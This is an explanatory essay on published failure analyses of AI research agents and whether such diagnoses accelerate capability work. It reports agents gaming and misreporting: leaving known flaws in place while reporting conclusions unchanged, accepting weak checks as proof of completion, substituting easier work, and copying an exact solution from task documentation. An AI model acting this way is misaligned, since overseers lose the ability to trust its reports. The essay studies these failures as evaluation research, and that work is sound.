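# Published failure analyses of AI research agents and whether they guide capability work

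## Research agents and the reports on why they fail

A research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and does machine learning research by designing experiments, writing the code, launching training jobs and reading the results. Evaluators and benchmark builders test such agents and often publish an account of what went wrong alongside the scores. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that started an inference job (a trained model answering requests) on one GPU, the processor that does most of the arithmetic for these models. Fifty-five steps later, while the inference job was still running, the agent launched a training job on the same machine that needed every GPU. The training job needed about 0.87 gigabytes more memory on a card that had only 0.76 of its 79 gigabytes free, so it stopped with an out-of-memory error.

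InnovatorBench consists of 20 tasks drawn from 14 influential papers. The agent gets a paper's research question, the data and a working codebase with the paper's innovation removed, and it tries to beat the paper's solution. A result at the baseline scores about 0, and one that matches the reference solution scores about 80. Like most tests of research agents, InnovatorBench relies on a verifier, a program or model that judges whether work is good enough. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) enters agents in 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build predictive models. RE-Bench sets agents seven research-engineering problems, with time limits that allow a comparison with human experts. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) survey such tests, including MLE-bench and RE-Bench, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* and object that tasks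 with an automatic score leave out open-ended research. They instead gave agents the questions of two unpublished papers and had researchers who wrote those papers grade the results.

The agent in the GPU case consisted of a language model and a scaffold, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory and sets the rules for when it acts and stops. (Many authors call this a harness.) Wu and colleagues' setup let the model run a job in the background while it did other things. When the record of the run neared the model's input limit, the agent condensed the earlier half into a summary. Both features may bear on the collision, because an agent has to keep track of the background jobs it starts, and a summary could easily omit one.

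Scaffolds make a large difference to scores. Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o under three of them, and it won medals in 8.7%, 4.4% and 0.8% of its attempts. Judging by the logs, part of the reason was that the model tended to end its runs early under the two weaker scaffolds, sometimes minutes into a 24-hour allowance, while the best scaffold kept prompting it to improve its score until it ran out of time or reached a cap on attempts. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) also shows the same base model doing far better under some scaffolds than under others. So before blaming a failure on the model, an evaluator has to put real effort into getting the model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation.

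Evaluators look for the reasons an agent failed in its log, the full record of what the model wrote, what it did and what the tools returned during one run. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, also count the agent's instructions and the grader's decision as part of the log. Logs can run to thousands of steps. A failure mode is a kind of failure that recurs across runs. A failure analysis is a study that uses logs or controlled variations to explain how and why an agent failed, rather than only reporting its score.

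### Five levels of detail

Wu and colleagues could have published much less detail about the GPU collision, or more, and how useful the case is to a developer depends on how much they included.

A score alone would not have shown developers what to fix in this run. The command that started the inference job loads a model with "DualAlign" in its name, which suggests that the run belonged to a task on implementing an algorithm of that name. All four models in the study scored 0 on that task. A developer can use the 0 to rank models, decide where to spend effort, and check later whether a new version does better. But an agent would get the same 0 for a crashed job, code that never ran, or sound engineering built on a poor idea, and in principle also for good work that a faulty grader rejected.

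Wu and colleagues classify the case as "Resource Mismanagement". A developer can use that label to go through their own agent's logs, count similar failures, and decide whether they deserve attention. But the label would fit both an agent that leaves seven GPUs idle and one that double-books them. Those two agents need different repairs, so a developer can't write a patch from the category alone.

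Wu and colleagues published a short narrative of the run. They print the command at step 174 that started the inference job, point to the training launch at step 229, and print the error that came back two steps later. A developer can rebuild the situation from this and guess at remedies, such as a scaffold that lists all running jobs before each launch. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's memory and attention degrading over more than 50 steps. That may well be right, but they did not test it against two other explanations that would produce the same sequence of events. The summary could have dropped the inference job, leaving the model nothing to remember, or the model could have known about the job and misjudged how much memory the job and the training run would need together. The first explanation calls for a better summary and the second for better estimates of memory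 use.

An ablation, an experiment that changes or removes one component and measures the effect on performance, could have shown whether the scaffold or the model was at fault. The InnovatorBench environment saves snapshots of a run and can branch from them, so an evaluator could restore the run to the moment before the training launch and repeat it several times under each of three conditions: unchanged, with one added line that lists the running jobs, and with the full record in place of the summary. If the added line prevents the collision, the repair is a small edit to the scaffold. If the collision still happens with the full record, the fault is probably in the model, and the repair requires training. In their paper on log analysis, Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment of roughly this sort. An ablation is the most directly useful result a report can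 give a developer, because it can fit in two sentences and provides both a cause and a remedy that somebody has already tried.

The full log is the longest form of disclosure and in some ways the least processed. It would show whether the inference job was still in the model's context at step 229, but not what the model would have done otherwise. Its main advantage is that developers can search it, by hand or with software, for failures that the evaluator never noticed or named. *Harness-R1* (2026) describes a nine-billion-parameter model trained to turn batches of failed runs into patches for the scaffold. The patches raised another model's average success rate from 44.3% to 53.6% on three benchmarks (WebShop, ALFWorld and DBBench), none of which tests machine learning research.

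Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) compared some of these levels directly in an experiment in *Meta-Harness*. They had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite the scaffold of a text classifier, and varied what it could see of earlier attempts. In all three versions, the agent saw the earlier code and scores. In the first it saw nothing else, in the second it also saw summaries written by a language model, and in the third it could search the raw logs.

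| What the coding agent saw, besides the code | Median accuracy of its scaffolds (%) | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Scores and summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Scores and full logs | 50.0 | 56.7 |

The summaries added almost nothing, and the logs added about 15 points. I think this is only weak evidence that failure categories and narratives help developers little more than a score does, and that evaluators help them most by releasing logs. Text classification is very different from research, and a language model's summary is a poor substitute for a diagnosis by people who have spent weeks with the runs. The coding agent also read logs from the scaffolds it was improving, whereas a published log usually records somebody else's agent, whose faults the developer's own agent may not share. Finally, the experiment never gave the coding agent the result of an ablation.

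### The roadmap effect

These reports are disputed because the detail that makes them informative may also help people build better agents. The GPU narrative is much more informative than a score of 0, both for a reader who wants to know how close AI is to automating its own development and for an engineer who wants to speed that up. Chan and colleagues warned that agents able to do open-ended machine learning research could improve frontier models faster than people can understand the effects, but released their benchmark anyway, partly to make that risk more visible. By contrast, a group that tests language model agents explained in *managing risks of our own work* that it had made significant redactions to its own report for fear of helping to advance agents. It was thinking of Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent whose author had credited a description of the group's evaluations as an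 inspiration, though it thought a similar project would probably have appeared soon anyway.

A separate worry is that benchmarks speed up capability work by giving developers a number to push up. MLE-bench may have done that. Its best agent won medals in about 17% of attempts in October 2024, and by February 2026 the leaderboard in the benchmark's public repository, *mle bench*, had entries at 61%, even excluding those whose builders admit to using leaked test labels. Developers can raise their scores with stronger models, more computing time and trial and error, without a diagnosis of why their agents failed. If the harm comes from scores, evaluators won't reduce it by keeping their diagnoses private.

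The roadmap effect is the part of the speed-up in capability work that occurs because developers learned what to fix from a published diagnosis. It occurs only if four conditions all hold.

1. The diagnosis is right.
2. It points to something that a developer can change.
3. The change makes agents better.
4. Developers would not have found it as soon by themselves.

The GPU case shows that, in practice, some of the conditions can be met without others. It is unclear whether the first is met, because the explanation that weak memory and attention caused the failure is plausible but untested. A developer working from a wrong explanation may still make an improvement by happening to tinker in the right area, but that improvement owes little to the report's diagnosis.

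The second condition depends on how the evaluator phrases the finding. "Degraded memory and attention" describes a property of the model and gives a developer no obvious line of code to edit. "The agent has no list of running jobs when it launches a new one" could describe the same event, and an engineer could act on it within the hour. Even when a diagnosis leads to an edit, the edit may not fix the failure. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) makes this point about agents that revise themselves, and counts a change as a repair only when a task that used to fail now succeeds.

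That still does not meet the third condition, because an agent can stop making one mistake and do no better overall. He's controlled experiments measured these outcomes separately, and success on the failure that prompted a revision did not reliably carry over to questions the revised agent had not seen. In the GPU case, it is hard even to tell how much the mistake affected the result. An out-of-memory error is easy to notice, so the agent may have shut down the inference job and restarted training a minute later, but the narrative stops before that point. The run may have belonged to the DualAlign task, on which every model scored 0. If so, an agent that no longer double-booked its GPUs might still have scored 0 for some other reason.

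The fourth condition concerns counterfactual lead time, which is how much sooner a repair arrives when somebody publishes the diagnosis than when developers have to find it themselves. It can be years for a subtle flaw that only a careful experiment reveals, or it can be zero. It was probably close to zero for the GPU collision, because any developer who ran a similar agent on a shared machine would have seen the same error message in their own logs. By August 2026, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues gave the two unpublished papers could use hundreds of hours of GPU time without trouble, and one of them worked out on its own why four rented GPU machines kept crashing and got them running again.

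## How failures are diagnosed

A published diagnosis helps developers decide what to fix only if it is correct, and that depends largely on how the evaluator reached it. Evaluators mainly either read the logs and sort the errors they find into types, or change the setup and run the agent again, as in an ablation. Sorting takes little enough effort to cover thousands of errors. Rerunning can take hours of GPU time per answer, but only rerunning tests a suspected cause.

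### Sorting errors from logs

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu et al., 2025) contains 461 tasks drawn from 51 papers presented at NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine learning conferences. The agent got a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. It had up to 40 minutes to design the experiment, write and run the code, and draw a conclusion. A language model, o3-mini, then compared its design, code and conclusion with a reference answer taken from the original paper. For some attempts, a separate program also ran the agent's code in a fresh environment to see whether it worked. The best agent got everything right, with working code, 0.5% of the time.

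Each score came with a written explanation of what was wrong, based on error messages or on differences from the reference answer. Kon and colleagues analyzed these explanations in two passes. In the first, they extracted 3,238 short observations. In the second, they used a language model to assign each observation to an existing failure type, or to a new one if none fitted. This produced 361 types, and they warn that some may overlap.

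| Phase | Most common failure type | Share of that phase's errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Leaving out variables that the experiment required | 19.8 |
| Implementation | Leaving out essential components | 39.7 |
| Execution | Misconfigured environment or dependencies | 29.4 |
| Conclusion | Missing content | 26.2 |

Variables are the factors that an experimenter varies, holds constant or measures. Dependencies are the software libraries that a program needs. The design figure comes from the full list in the appendix. The shorter list in the body of the paper omits that type, which makes incomplete or misclassified variables look like the top design error, at 16.1%.

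Each percentage is a share of the errors within one phase, so the table doesn't show that implementation is a bigger problem than execution, or that 39.7% of attempts lacked an essential component. The ranking also depends on how finely the language model divided the errors into types, so a developer who worked down the list in order would partly be following the model's choice of labels. In the execution phase, for example, "missing dependency" is a separate type with 11.9% of the errors. Adding it and two smaller dependency types to the top entry brings the total to about 44%.

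The bigger difficulty is that these are mostly counts of symptoms, meaning whatever the log or the grader shows to be wrong. They mostly don't identify causes, which are the things that would have changed the result if they had been different. For example, an agent that leaves out its conclusions may have had little to conclude because its training job crashed, its 40 minutes ran out, or it never ran the experiment. Kon and colleagues saw signs of the last two. Agents under one scaffold often gave plausible answers without running anything, and agents under the other often used up all their time. Teaching either kind of agent to write better conclusions would probably achieve very little. In another 2.7% of conclusion errors, the agent returned an error message instead of a conclusion, so something had presumably broken earlier.

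Some execution errors may come from the evaluator's setup rather than the agent. These include failures of Docker, the software that isolates each run (0.9%), missing credentials for the model-hosting site Hugging Face (0.9%) and too little shared memory for loading data (1.4%). A missing library is also ambiguous, because the final check used a fresh environment. The agent could have installed the library and run its code successfully, but forgotten to record the installation. Instructing it to save a list of requirements would fix that without improving its research skill.

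Counting symptoms also gives a poor estimate of how much a repair would help. Kon and colleagues applied progressively stricter criteria to the attempts whose code they had run. When they required a correct design, conclusion and implementation, 0.4% passed, and when they also required the code to run, 0.2% did. Fixing every execution error would therefore have raised the rate of complete success by only 0.2 percentage points, unless working code also led to better conclusions. Most attempts had several faults, so repairing one would have left the others.

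Sorting failures is still useful for finding where runs visibly go wrong and which errors recur often enough to deserve an experiment. One carefully read log is enough to establish just that agents sometimes do a certain thing.

### Changing the setup and running again

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, went further and tested rival explanations. They started with 1,387 papers that leading conferences in 2025 had singled out for distinction, and ended up with five. From each paper's code they removed the new method but kept the data, the evaluation scripts and the older methods that the paper had set out to beat, which serve as baselines. The five tasks are:

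- teaching an image classifier new classes without making it forget old ones (continual learning)
- splitting materials-science text into units that a language model can process
- matching images with captions when the queries differ from the training data
- explaining a model's predictions about time series
- choosing or generating the past experience from which a reinforcement learning system learns (replay buffers)

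The tasks contain 39 sub-tasks in total, usually the same problem on different datasets. Each task has a primary sub-task that the agent should attempt first.

The main agent was GPT-5 in a simple scaffold that Garikaparthi and colleagues had tuned on three other tasks. It had one GPU, 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. It could search the web, but not for the papers themselves. It attempted each task three times and beat the strongest baseline on the primary sub-task in only 1 of the 15 runs. On average it completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks. The one success was on time-series explanation, where the agent scored 0.589 on one of the two main measures, against 0.463 for the method in the original paper, but fell short on the other (0.525 against 0.602).

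Garikaparthi and colleagues considered three explanations for why the other 14 runs failed: the agent had too little time and money, it couldn't identify what to try, or its scaffold was inadequate.

Giving the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 did not improve results, and the agent spent much of the extra time on retries. This is decent evidence that the best runs were not simply cut short. The evidence is weaker for the bad runs, which nobody extended. Money was probably not the constraint in most cases, because the average spend was $5.50 or less on four of the five tasks.

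To test the second, they gave the agent a short description of the missing method's core idea, without code or settings, and ran it once on each task. They reasoned that if the agent did much better with the hint, its main weakness was choosing what to try, and if it did about the same, the main weakness was execution, meaning the engineering, debugging and careful evaluation that turn an idea into a result. The scores below are fractions of the original paper's result. A score just under 1 can still be a failure, because the baselines often come close to 1.

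| Task | Average of three ordinary runs | Best of three | One run with the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Materials text | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Image and caption matching | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Time-series explanation | 0.64 | 1.07 | no accepted result |
| Replay buffers | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

Garikaparthi and colleagues concluded that execution was the stronger bottleneck. The best argument for this is that none of the runs given a hint beat the strongest baseline, even though the hint described an idea that had already beaten it. On the replay task, the agent's plan correctly described the method, which depends on a model that generates synthetic experience, but the agent's version never produced any. It scored about 71, compared with about 4,100 in the paper.

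The hinted run did far better than the best ordinary run on the materials task, but this apparent exception seems to reflect better execution more than a better idea. The primary sub-task covers two datasets, and the hinted run came out ahead overall because no ordinary run got results on both. It scored 67.5 and 75.7, while separate ordinary runs had reached 83.3 on the first dataset and 82.3 on the second.

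The ordinary runs on continual learning also suggest that results depended largely on execution. All three combined well-known techniques in similar ways, but they reached roughly 93%, 21% and 4% of the baseline. Their ideas were too similar to explain much of that spread. The best run was stuck at 12% for hours until the agent fixed a numerical instability in its code.

I am more convinced that bad execution causes failures than that bad ideas do not. A single hinted run should be compared with the average ordinary run, not with the best of three, and by that comparison the hint raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.53. The 0.53 counts the time-series run as zero because the grading script rejected its results, which were in the wrong folders. The agent had implemented the hinted method and its results were valid, so including them would raise the hinted average to about 0.69. The hinted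 and ordinary scores are hardly "about the same", although a single run per task is too few to tell whether a difference of this size is real.

The hint also gave the agent both a better idea and, on some tasks, a harder program to write. Building a model that generates synthetic experience is much more difficult than reweighting the experience already in the buffer, which was closer to what the agent tried by itself. It would help to run the reverse experiment, in which a skilled engineer implements the agent's own ideas. If these implementations beat the baseline, the ideas were good enough and execution was the problem, but if they still lost, better engineering alone would not have been enough.

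### What can make a diagnosis wrong

Weak elicitation is the most basic threat to diagnosis. Kirgis and colleagues' paper on log analysis reports that tool-use errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks in some evaluations, and that adding a missing tool frequently improved performance by over 10%. Grading errors are another threat. The paper also reports that CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published results, underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17% because its grader accepted too narrow a range of answers.

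Garikaparthi and colleagues tried other scaffolds to address this threat. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, averaged 0.62 with GPT-5.2-Codex, and Anthropic's Claude Code averaged 0.24 with Opus 4.5. A version of their own scaffold meant to handle parallel jobs better also did badly. They report that the same bottlenecks remained. But the commercial agents differed from the original in both model and scaffold and had twice the initial budget, so the comparison can't isolate the scaffold's effect. In EXP-Bench, the obvious worry is the 40-minute limit. An agent that leaves out a component may not know it is needed, or may be short of time.

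Faults in the setup can also go unnoticed for a long time. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a scaffold from a benchmark's official code that included real test questions among its worked examples. The evaluators found this through automated log analysis only after they had finished testing the agent. The flaw would have made the agent look better than it was, so an analyst who studied only failed runs could easily have missed it.

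Small numbers of runs are a problem even when the setup is sound. If the 15 ResearchGym runs were independent, one success would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 32% (a 95% confidence interval). They were not fully independent, since they came from only five tasks. Explanations of why runs differed are even less certain. Garikaparthi and colleagues attribute their one successful run to disciplined, step-by-step experimentation. They may be right, but they can't tell from a single success whether it was due to discipline or luck.

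Evaluators increasingly have language models read the logs and label the failures, but the models often disagree. *ReCast* (2026) had three models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, each pick the step where each failed run went wrong. All the valid answers agreed in 766 of 1,496 runs, or 51%. Two of three agreed in another 346, and people reviewed the remaining 384. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because models can share a blind spot. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) warns that model judges can be unreliable, particularly on long logs. A further complication in EXP-Bench is that o3-mini graded the work and also powered the top-ranked agent.

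Checking the model's labels by hand helps, but what the check measures depends on which logs people read. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports a hand check of a sample of the logs that its tool had flagged, which measures how many of the flags were correct. To find out how many problems the tool missed, people must also read logs that it did not flag.

Human annotators also disagree. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators judged which agent was responsible for each failed run by a team of agents, and at which step. Their first-round agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They then discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which studies errors by language models rather than agents, reports a similar pattern. Two annotators initially agreed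 on 71.4% of 21 cases from one dataset, and on 88.2% of cases after aligning their definitions. Discussion makes labels more consistent but not necessarily correct, since annotators can settle on the same mistake.

Some of this disagreement comes from requiring annotators to name a single cause when there isn't one. The annotation guidelines in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) required annotators to blame exactly one agent and one step, even if no agent had made an obvious mistake, and allowed for some subjectivity. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) mentions runs in which the same failure could be a reasoning error or the result of a tool that returned nothing useful. As with the GPU collision, the two explanations call for different fixes.

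ResearchGym also gives conflicting diagnoses. According to its main text, execution is the stronger bottleneck. According to its appendix on continual learning, the primary bottleneck was ideas, because all three runs settled on similar methods and none discovered the central step of the missing method. The two diagnoses may explain different results. Poor execution probably explains why two of the runs ended so far below the baseline, and a lack of ideas may explain why the third, which worked reasonably well, did not pass it. But the hinted run had the right idea and reached only about 89% of the baseline, so the explanation for the third run remains a guess.

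### What to check before believing a published cause

When a report gives a cause for a failure, the most useful check is whether an experiment tested that cause. Without one, the explanation is a hypothesis, though perhaps a very good one, and it helps to think of a rival explanation and see whether anything in the report rules it out.

Interpreting the reported numbers also requires knowing the denominator of each percentage, whether a single run is compared with an average or a hand-picked best, and how missing results affect the score. In ResearchGym, one rejected folder layout changed how useful a hint appeared to be.

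If the logs are public, as they are for ResearchGym, reading even a handful can reveal a label that doesn't fit or an error that came from the evaluator's machine. The sample should include successful runs, because a supposed mistake that also appears in those may have had little to do with the failures.

Finally, the reader should check which models the evaluator tested. EXP-Bench tested models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its diagnosis of their failures could be correct and still of little use to a developer whose current model no longer makes those mistakes.

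## What the reports say goes wrong

Models have improved a great deal since EXP-Bench. In August 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported the fullest account of how newer models fail at research, based on experiments with two unpublished papers. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent writes its own paper on the same question without seeing the original authors' methods or findings, and those authors review it as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

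Both original papers were NeurIPS submissions. One was about whether researchers can separate a language model's persona into traits and control each by changing the model's weights. The other was about building a detector that warns, before the correct answers are available, when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. Kirgis and colleagues gave each question to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, with $3,000 in model credits, GPU time and web access. The agents had five days, then a sixth because they had handed in drafts that fell short of acceptance by their own estimate.

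The reviewers gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 (reject) and the detector paper 1 out of 6 (strong reject). They knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach, so the exact scores deserve some caution. But NeurIPS would have rejected both papers without review, because they ran onto a tenth page and the limit was nine.

The agents did much better at the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, collected outside reviews by browser and email, and typeset complete papers. The only technical obstacle they could not get past was a bug in OpenClaw, which Kirgis and colleagues patched. The reviewers also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to ones they had tried themselves.

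Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and attributed the rejections to five failure modes: poor judgment about what makes research publishable, uncreative responses to problems with the research design, failure to back out of dead ends, poor awareness of time and budget, and drift from instructions. They saw nearly all of these again when they repeated the detector experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. They did not test the causes with ablations, and the coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment or had settled on a belief too early.

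### Experiment design and judgment

Agents often run experiments that can't answer the question. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the research questions of 30 published studies of language models, but not the methods or results. A language model compared each claim in an agent's conclusions with the published findings. The score combines the share of the agent's claims that were correct with the share of the findings it recovered. The best agent, Claude Code with Sonnet 4, averaged 46.7 out of 100.

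One of the studies tested whether a patient's race affects a language model's medical predictions. The researchers had removed every indication of race from clinical notes, then added a race label and changed nothing else, so any difference in the predictions had to come from the label. All four agents skipped the removal and added labels to notes that still contained clues about the patient, so they could not separate the label's effect from that of the clues. Two of the agents scored 0 in every run. By contrast, the best score was 91.7 on a question that almost specifies the experiment to run, about how accuracy depends on where the relevant document sits in a long prompt.

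Wang and colleagues traced most errors to planning and to drawing conclusions, and fewer to writing or running code. They used a language model to label the stage where each error arose, then checked the labels.

The agent that worked on the detector also drew a conclusion that went beyond its results. It tried six approaches, mostly on data it had shifted artificially, and when they failed it argued that nothing inside the model could help. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". A reviewer that Kirgis and colleagues had built into the setup had already raised the same objection. This reviewer was a second copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and a review form, and it never recommended acceptance in some fifteen rounds of review across the two projects. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and they gave too much weight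 to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that these models may be better at judging research than at producing it. If so, developers could use an AI reviewer to train agents. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

Larger studies also find that agents notice problems without fixing them. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, ran eight combinations of model and scaffold on 100 tasks from seven scientific fields. They had a judging agent search the files of all 800 runs for 45 types of failure. It found that in 82.5% of runs, the agent had identified a critical flaw in its own work and reported the conclusion unchanged. The judge agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement), but Fei and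 colleagues are less confident in the group of labels that includes this one.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked scientists, most of them at US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and to say what a successful follow-up must contain. Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met all the conditions. The researchers read the logs of 64 attempts and found three recurring behaviors:

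- accepting weak checks as proof that the work was complete or correct (58 attempts)
- recognizing an unmet requirement and carrying on without fixing it (34)
- replacing the required work with something smaller or easier (21)

The sample is described as coming from 105 papers by all nine agents, but those agents wrote 135, so these counts may leave out the two newest models.

Agents do much better when they have a number to improve. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on software that turns videos of fruit flies into statistics about their behavior. For locating points on a fly's body, the agents had labeled examples and a measure of error. In all 11 attempts where they made more than one version, the last was better than the first, and in 9 of them they submitted their best.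 For tracking whole flies through a video, the agents had to devise their own check. None of the 12 tracking attempts passed, and in 4 of the 8 with more than one version, the agent submitted a version worse than its first.

The two tasks also differ in difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the measure. But the pattern fits the results of another study. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to raise a smaller model's score on five benchmarks by changing its training and scaffold. The score rose in 29 of 30 runs, though the agents could practice on the tasks used for scoring. Fei and colleagues found that a numerical target can create a different problem. One agent was supposed to learn the solution of an equation from data, but it copied the exact solution from the task's documentation.

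### Debugging and monitoring

In 2025, some agents still struggled to produce working code. On InnovatorBench, Kimi-K2 failed to write correct code in most cases, and GLM-4.5 sometimes gave its tools the wrong settings and stalled before training began. When Wu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 the reference solution as a hint, its average score fell from 24.0 to 13.9. The hint helped on the tasks that required the most exploration, but on the data tasks the agent made mistakes implementing the solution and scored lower than it had with simpler methods of its own.

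By August 2026, engineering faults such as crashes and broken commands made up only 7.9% of the failures that Fei and colleagues counted. But the judge found about 16 failures per run, so runs still averaged more than one engineering fault each. Engineering problems can also return when tasks need more computing. On additional FIRE-Bench tasks that required training neural networks, the main source of failure shifted from planning to writing and running the code.

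Agents also misjudge jobs that are running well. Horstmann and colleagues describe four cases in which an agent stopped a training run after mistaking CPU time for elapsed time. CPU time adds up the work of every processor core, so a program that keeps 32 cores busy for an hour uses 32 hours of CPU time. The agents believed their jobs had been running 13 to 42 times longer than they had. In another attempt, the agent stopped a training run after three passes through the data because the run had supposedly stopped improving. It then switched to a method that did worse at first and let that one continue.

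These mistakes look easier to fix than poor judgment, since a scaffold could display the elapsed time beside every job. In two sessions, Claude Code tried to stop other processes with a command broad enough to stop Claude Code as well, and that mistake also looks easier to fix.

A missing experiment is harder to notice because it produces no error message. In one of the runs that Lee and colleagues examined, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of methods at two sizes, but its launch script included only one of the sizes. The agent then wrote a program to check for missing results, using the launch script as the source for its list of expected experiments. The program reported that all 41 experiments were complete, although four others in the plan had never started. The agent kept relying on this program in later reviews.

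### Persistence over long runs

The agent working on personas planned to explore for about 42 hours and compare three methods. It got some positive results from the first method, dropped the other two and stopped exploring after 5 hours. The detector agent ruled out all six of its approaches within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left and could have started a new copy of itself with no memory of the failed attempts, but it never changed direction again. Instead it wrote a paper about why the task was impossible.

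The setup may have encouraged this, because it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure. Still, a human researcher with four days left would probably have tried something else.

GPT-5.6 Sol did much the same in one of the follow-up projects that Lee and colleagues set. Its method beat the baseline on part of the data but lost on the full dataset, missed the efficiency target and did worse on three new materials. After substantial attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged these failures and wrote the paper anyway. Nobody had set a time limit, and the scientist who proposed the project had asked for a method that worked, though reporting a negative result honestly is good science and scientists also have to stop somewhere.

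Agents also lose track of instructions. Besides exceeding the page limit, the agents in the shadow evaluations acknowledged rules about how long to explore and then ignored them, and one never used the review that Kirgis and colleagues had bought for it. Kirgis and colleagues blame the summaries that replace older parts of the record as a run gets longer. The OpenClaw bug may also have contributed, since it forced the persona agent to restart its session 5 times and the detector agent 14 times, and each restart erased some context. But the bug probably doesn't explain the failures as a whole, because the rerun in Codex had most of the same problems without it.

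One of the oldest complaints about research agents is that they stop early. In 2024, GPT-4o often ended its runs early on MLE-bench. Kirgis and colleagues cite a note on the PostTrainBench leaderboard saying that someone had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before the deadline. In early tests by Lee and colleagues, agents often quit without a complete submission, so the researchers restarted each agent up to five times unless it judged its work finished. In October 2026, Meng and colleagues reported that the GPT agents in their main experiment chose to end every one of their runs. On two of the five benchmarks, GPT-6 Sol submitted a system without completing any evaluation of it.

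Builders now write instructions to discourage agents from stopping early. *EnvOpt* (November 2026), a paper about agents that optimize other agents' working environments, includes a prompt that tells the research agent not to stop early and to treat one improvement as a start. The prompt also warns that ending a turn to wait for a job will end the whole session, a warning that addresses a quirk of the setup as much as a weakness of the model.

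### Time, money and compute

In one InnovatorBench run, an agent killed a training job that needed about 10 hours, even though it had about 21 hours left. It reasoned that time was limited and that a simpler approach might train faster. Wu and colleagues call this impatience.

The agents in the shadow evaluations also behaved as if they were short of time or money when they weren't. The persona agent used just over a third of its model credits and the detector agent about 40%. One declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Both could check their remaining time and money at any moment, and often did, but they used the information poorly. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models trained on human writing have little sense of how much an agent can do in an hour.

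GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake. It used up the same $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses, which left too little for a large experiment or for writing. Kirgis and colleagues classify both behaviors as poor resource awareness, but telling agents to spend more freely would help Opus 4.8 and make GPT-5.6 Sol worse.

An agent can also put its effort into the wrong part of a task. Fei and colleagues describe a task with six parts, scored by the average improvement over a reference method. One part scored −12.1, and the agent correctly identified it as the main problem. After one more failed attempt on it, the agent spent the rest of its effort on a part where it was already ahead of the reference, raising that score from 0.38 to 0.79. The average rose from −2.03 to −1.96. Reducing the worst part's deficit by 4% would have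 raised the average slightly more. However, the agent had concluded that the data were too limited for further progress on that part. Its choice was sensible if that conclusion was right, but nobody seems to have checked.

There is only weak evidence that agents would do better if they spent more of their budget. In the main experiment by Meng and colleagues, each model had $2,500 for five runs. GPT-6 Sol used 6.5% of it and came last, while Opus 5.5 used 83% and came second. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did better than GPT-6 Astra while spending less. Doubling the budget improved three of four results, two of them only slightly, and made the fourth worse. Lee and colleagues found no sign that a given agent did better on the projects where it worked longer, though harder projects may take more time. Kirgis and colleagues expect that more time would have produced longer papers with the same central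 faults.

### Which failures have lasted

| Report | Newest models | Coding and running experiments | Judgment and persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, October 2025 | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 | Some models rarely wrote correct code | Killed a job that had time to finish |
| Wang and colleagues, February 2026 | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 | A minority of errors | Left out controls |
| Horstmann and colleagues, June 2026 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | Several stages solved | Submitted versions worse than earlier ones |
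| Kirgis and colleagues, August 2026 | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol | Nearly everything worked | Stuck with weak approaches |
| Fei and colleagues, August 2026 | Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 | 7.9% of failures | Left known flaws in place |
| Lee and colleagues, October 2026 | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | Not counted separately | Accepted weak checks |
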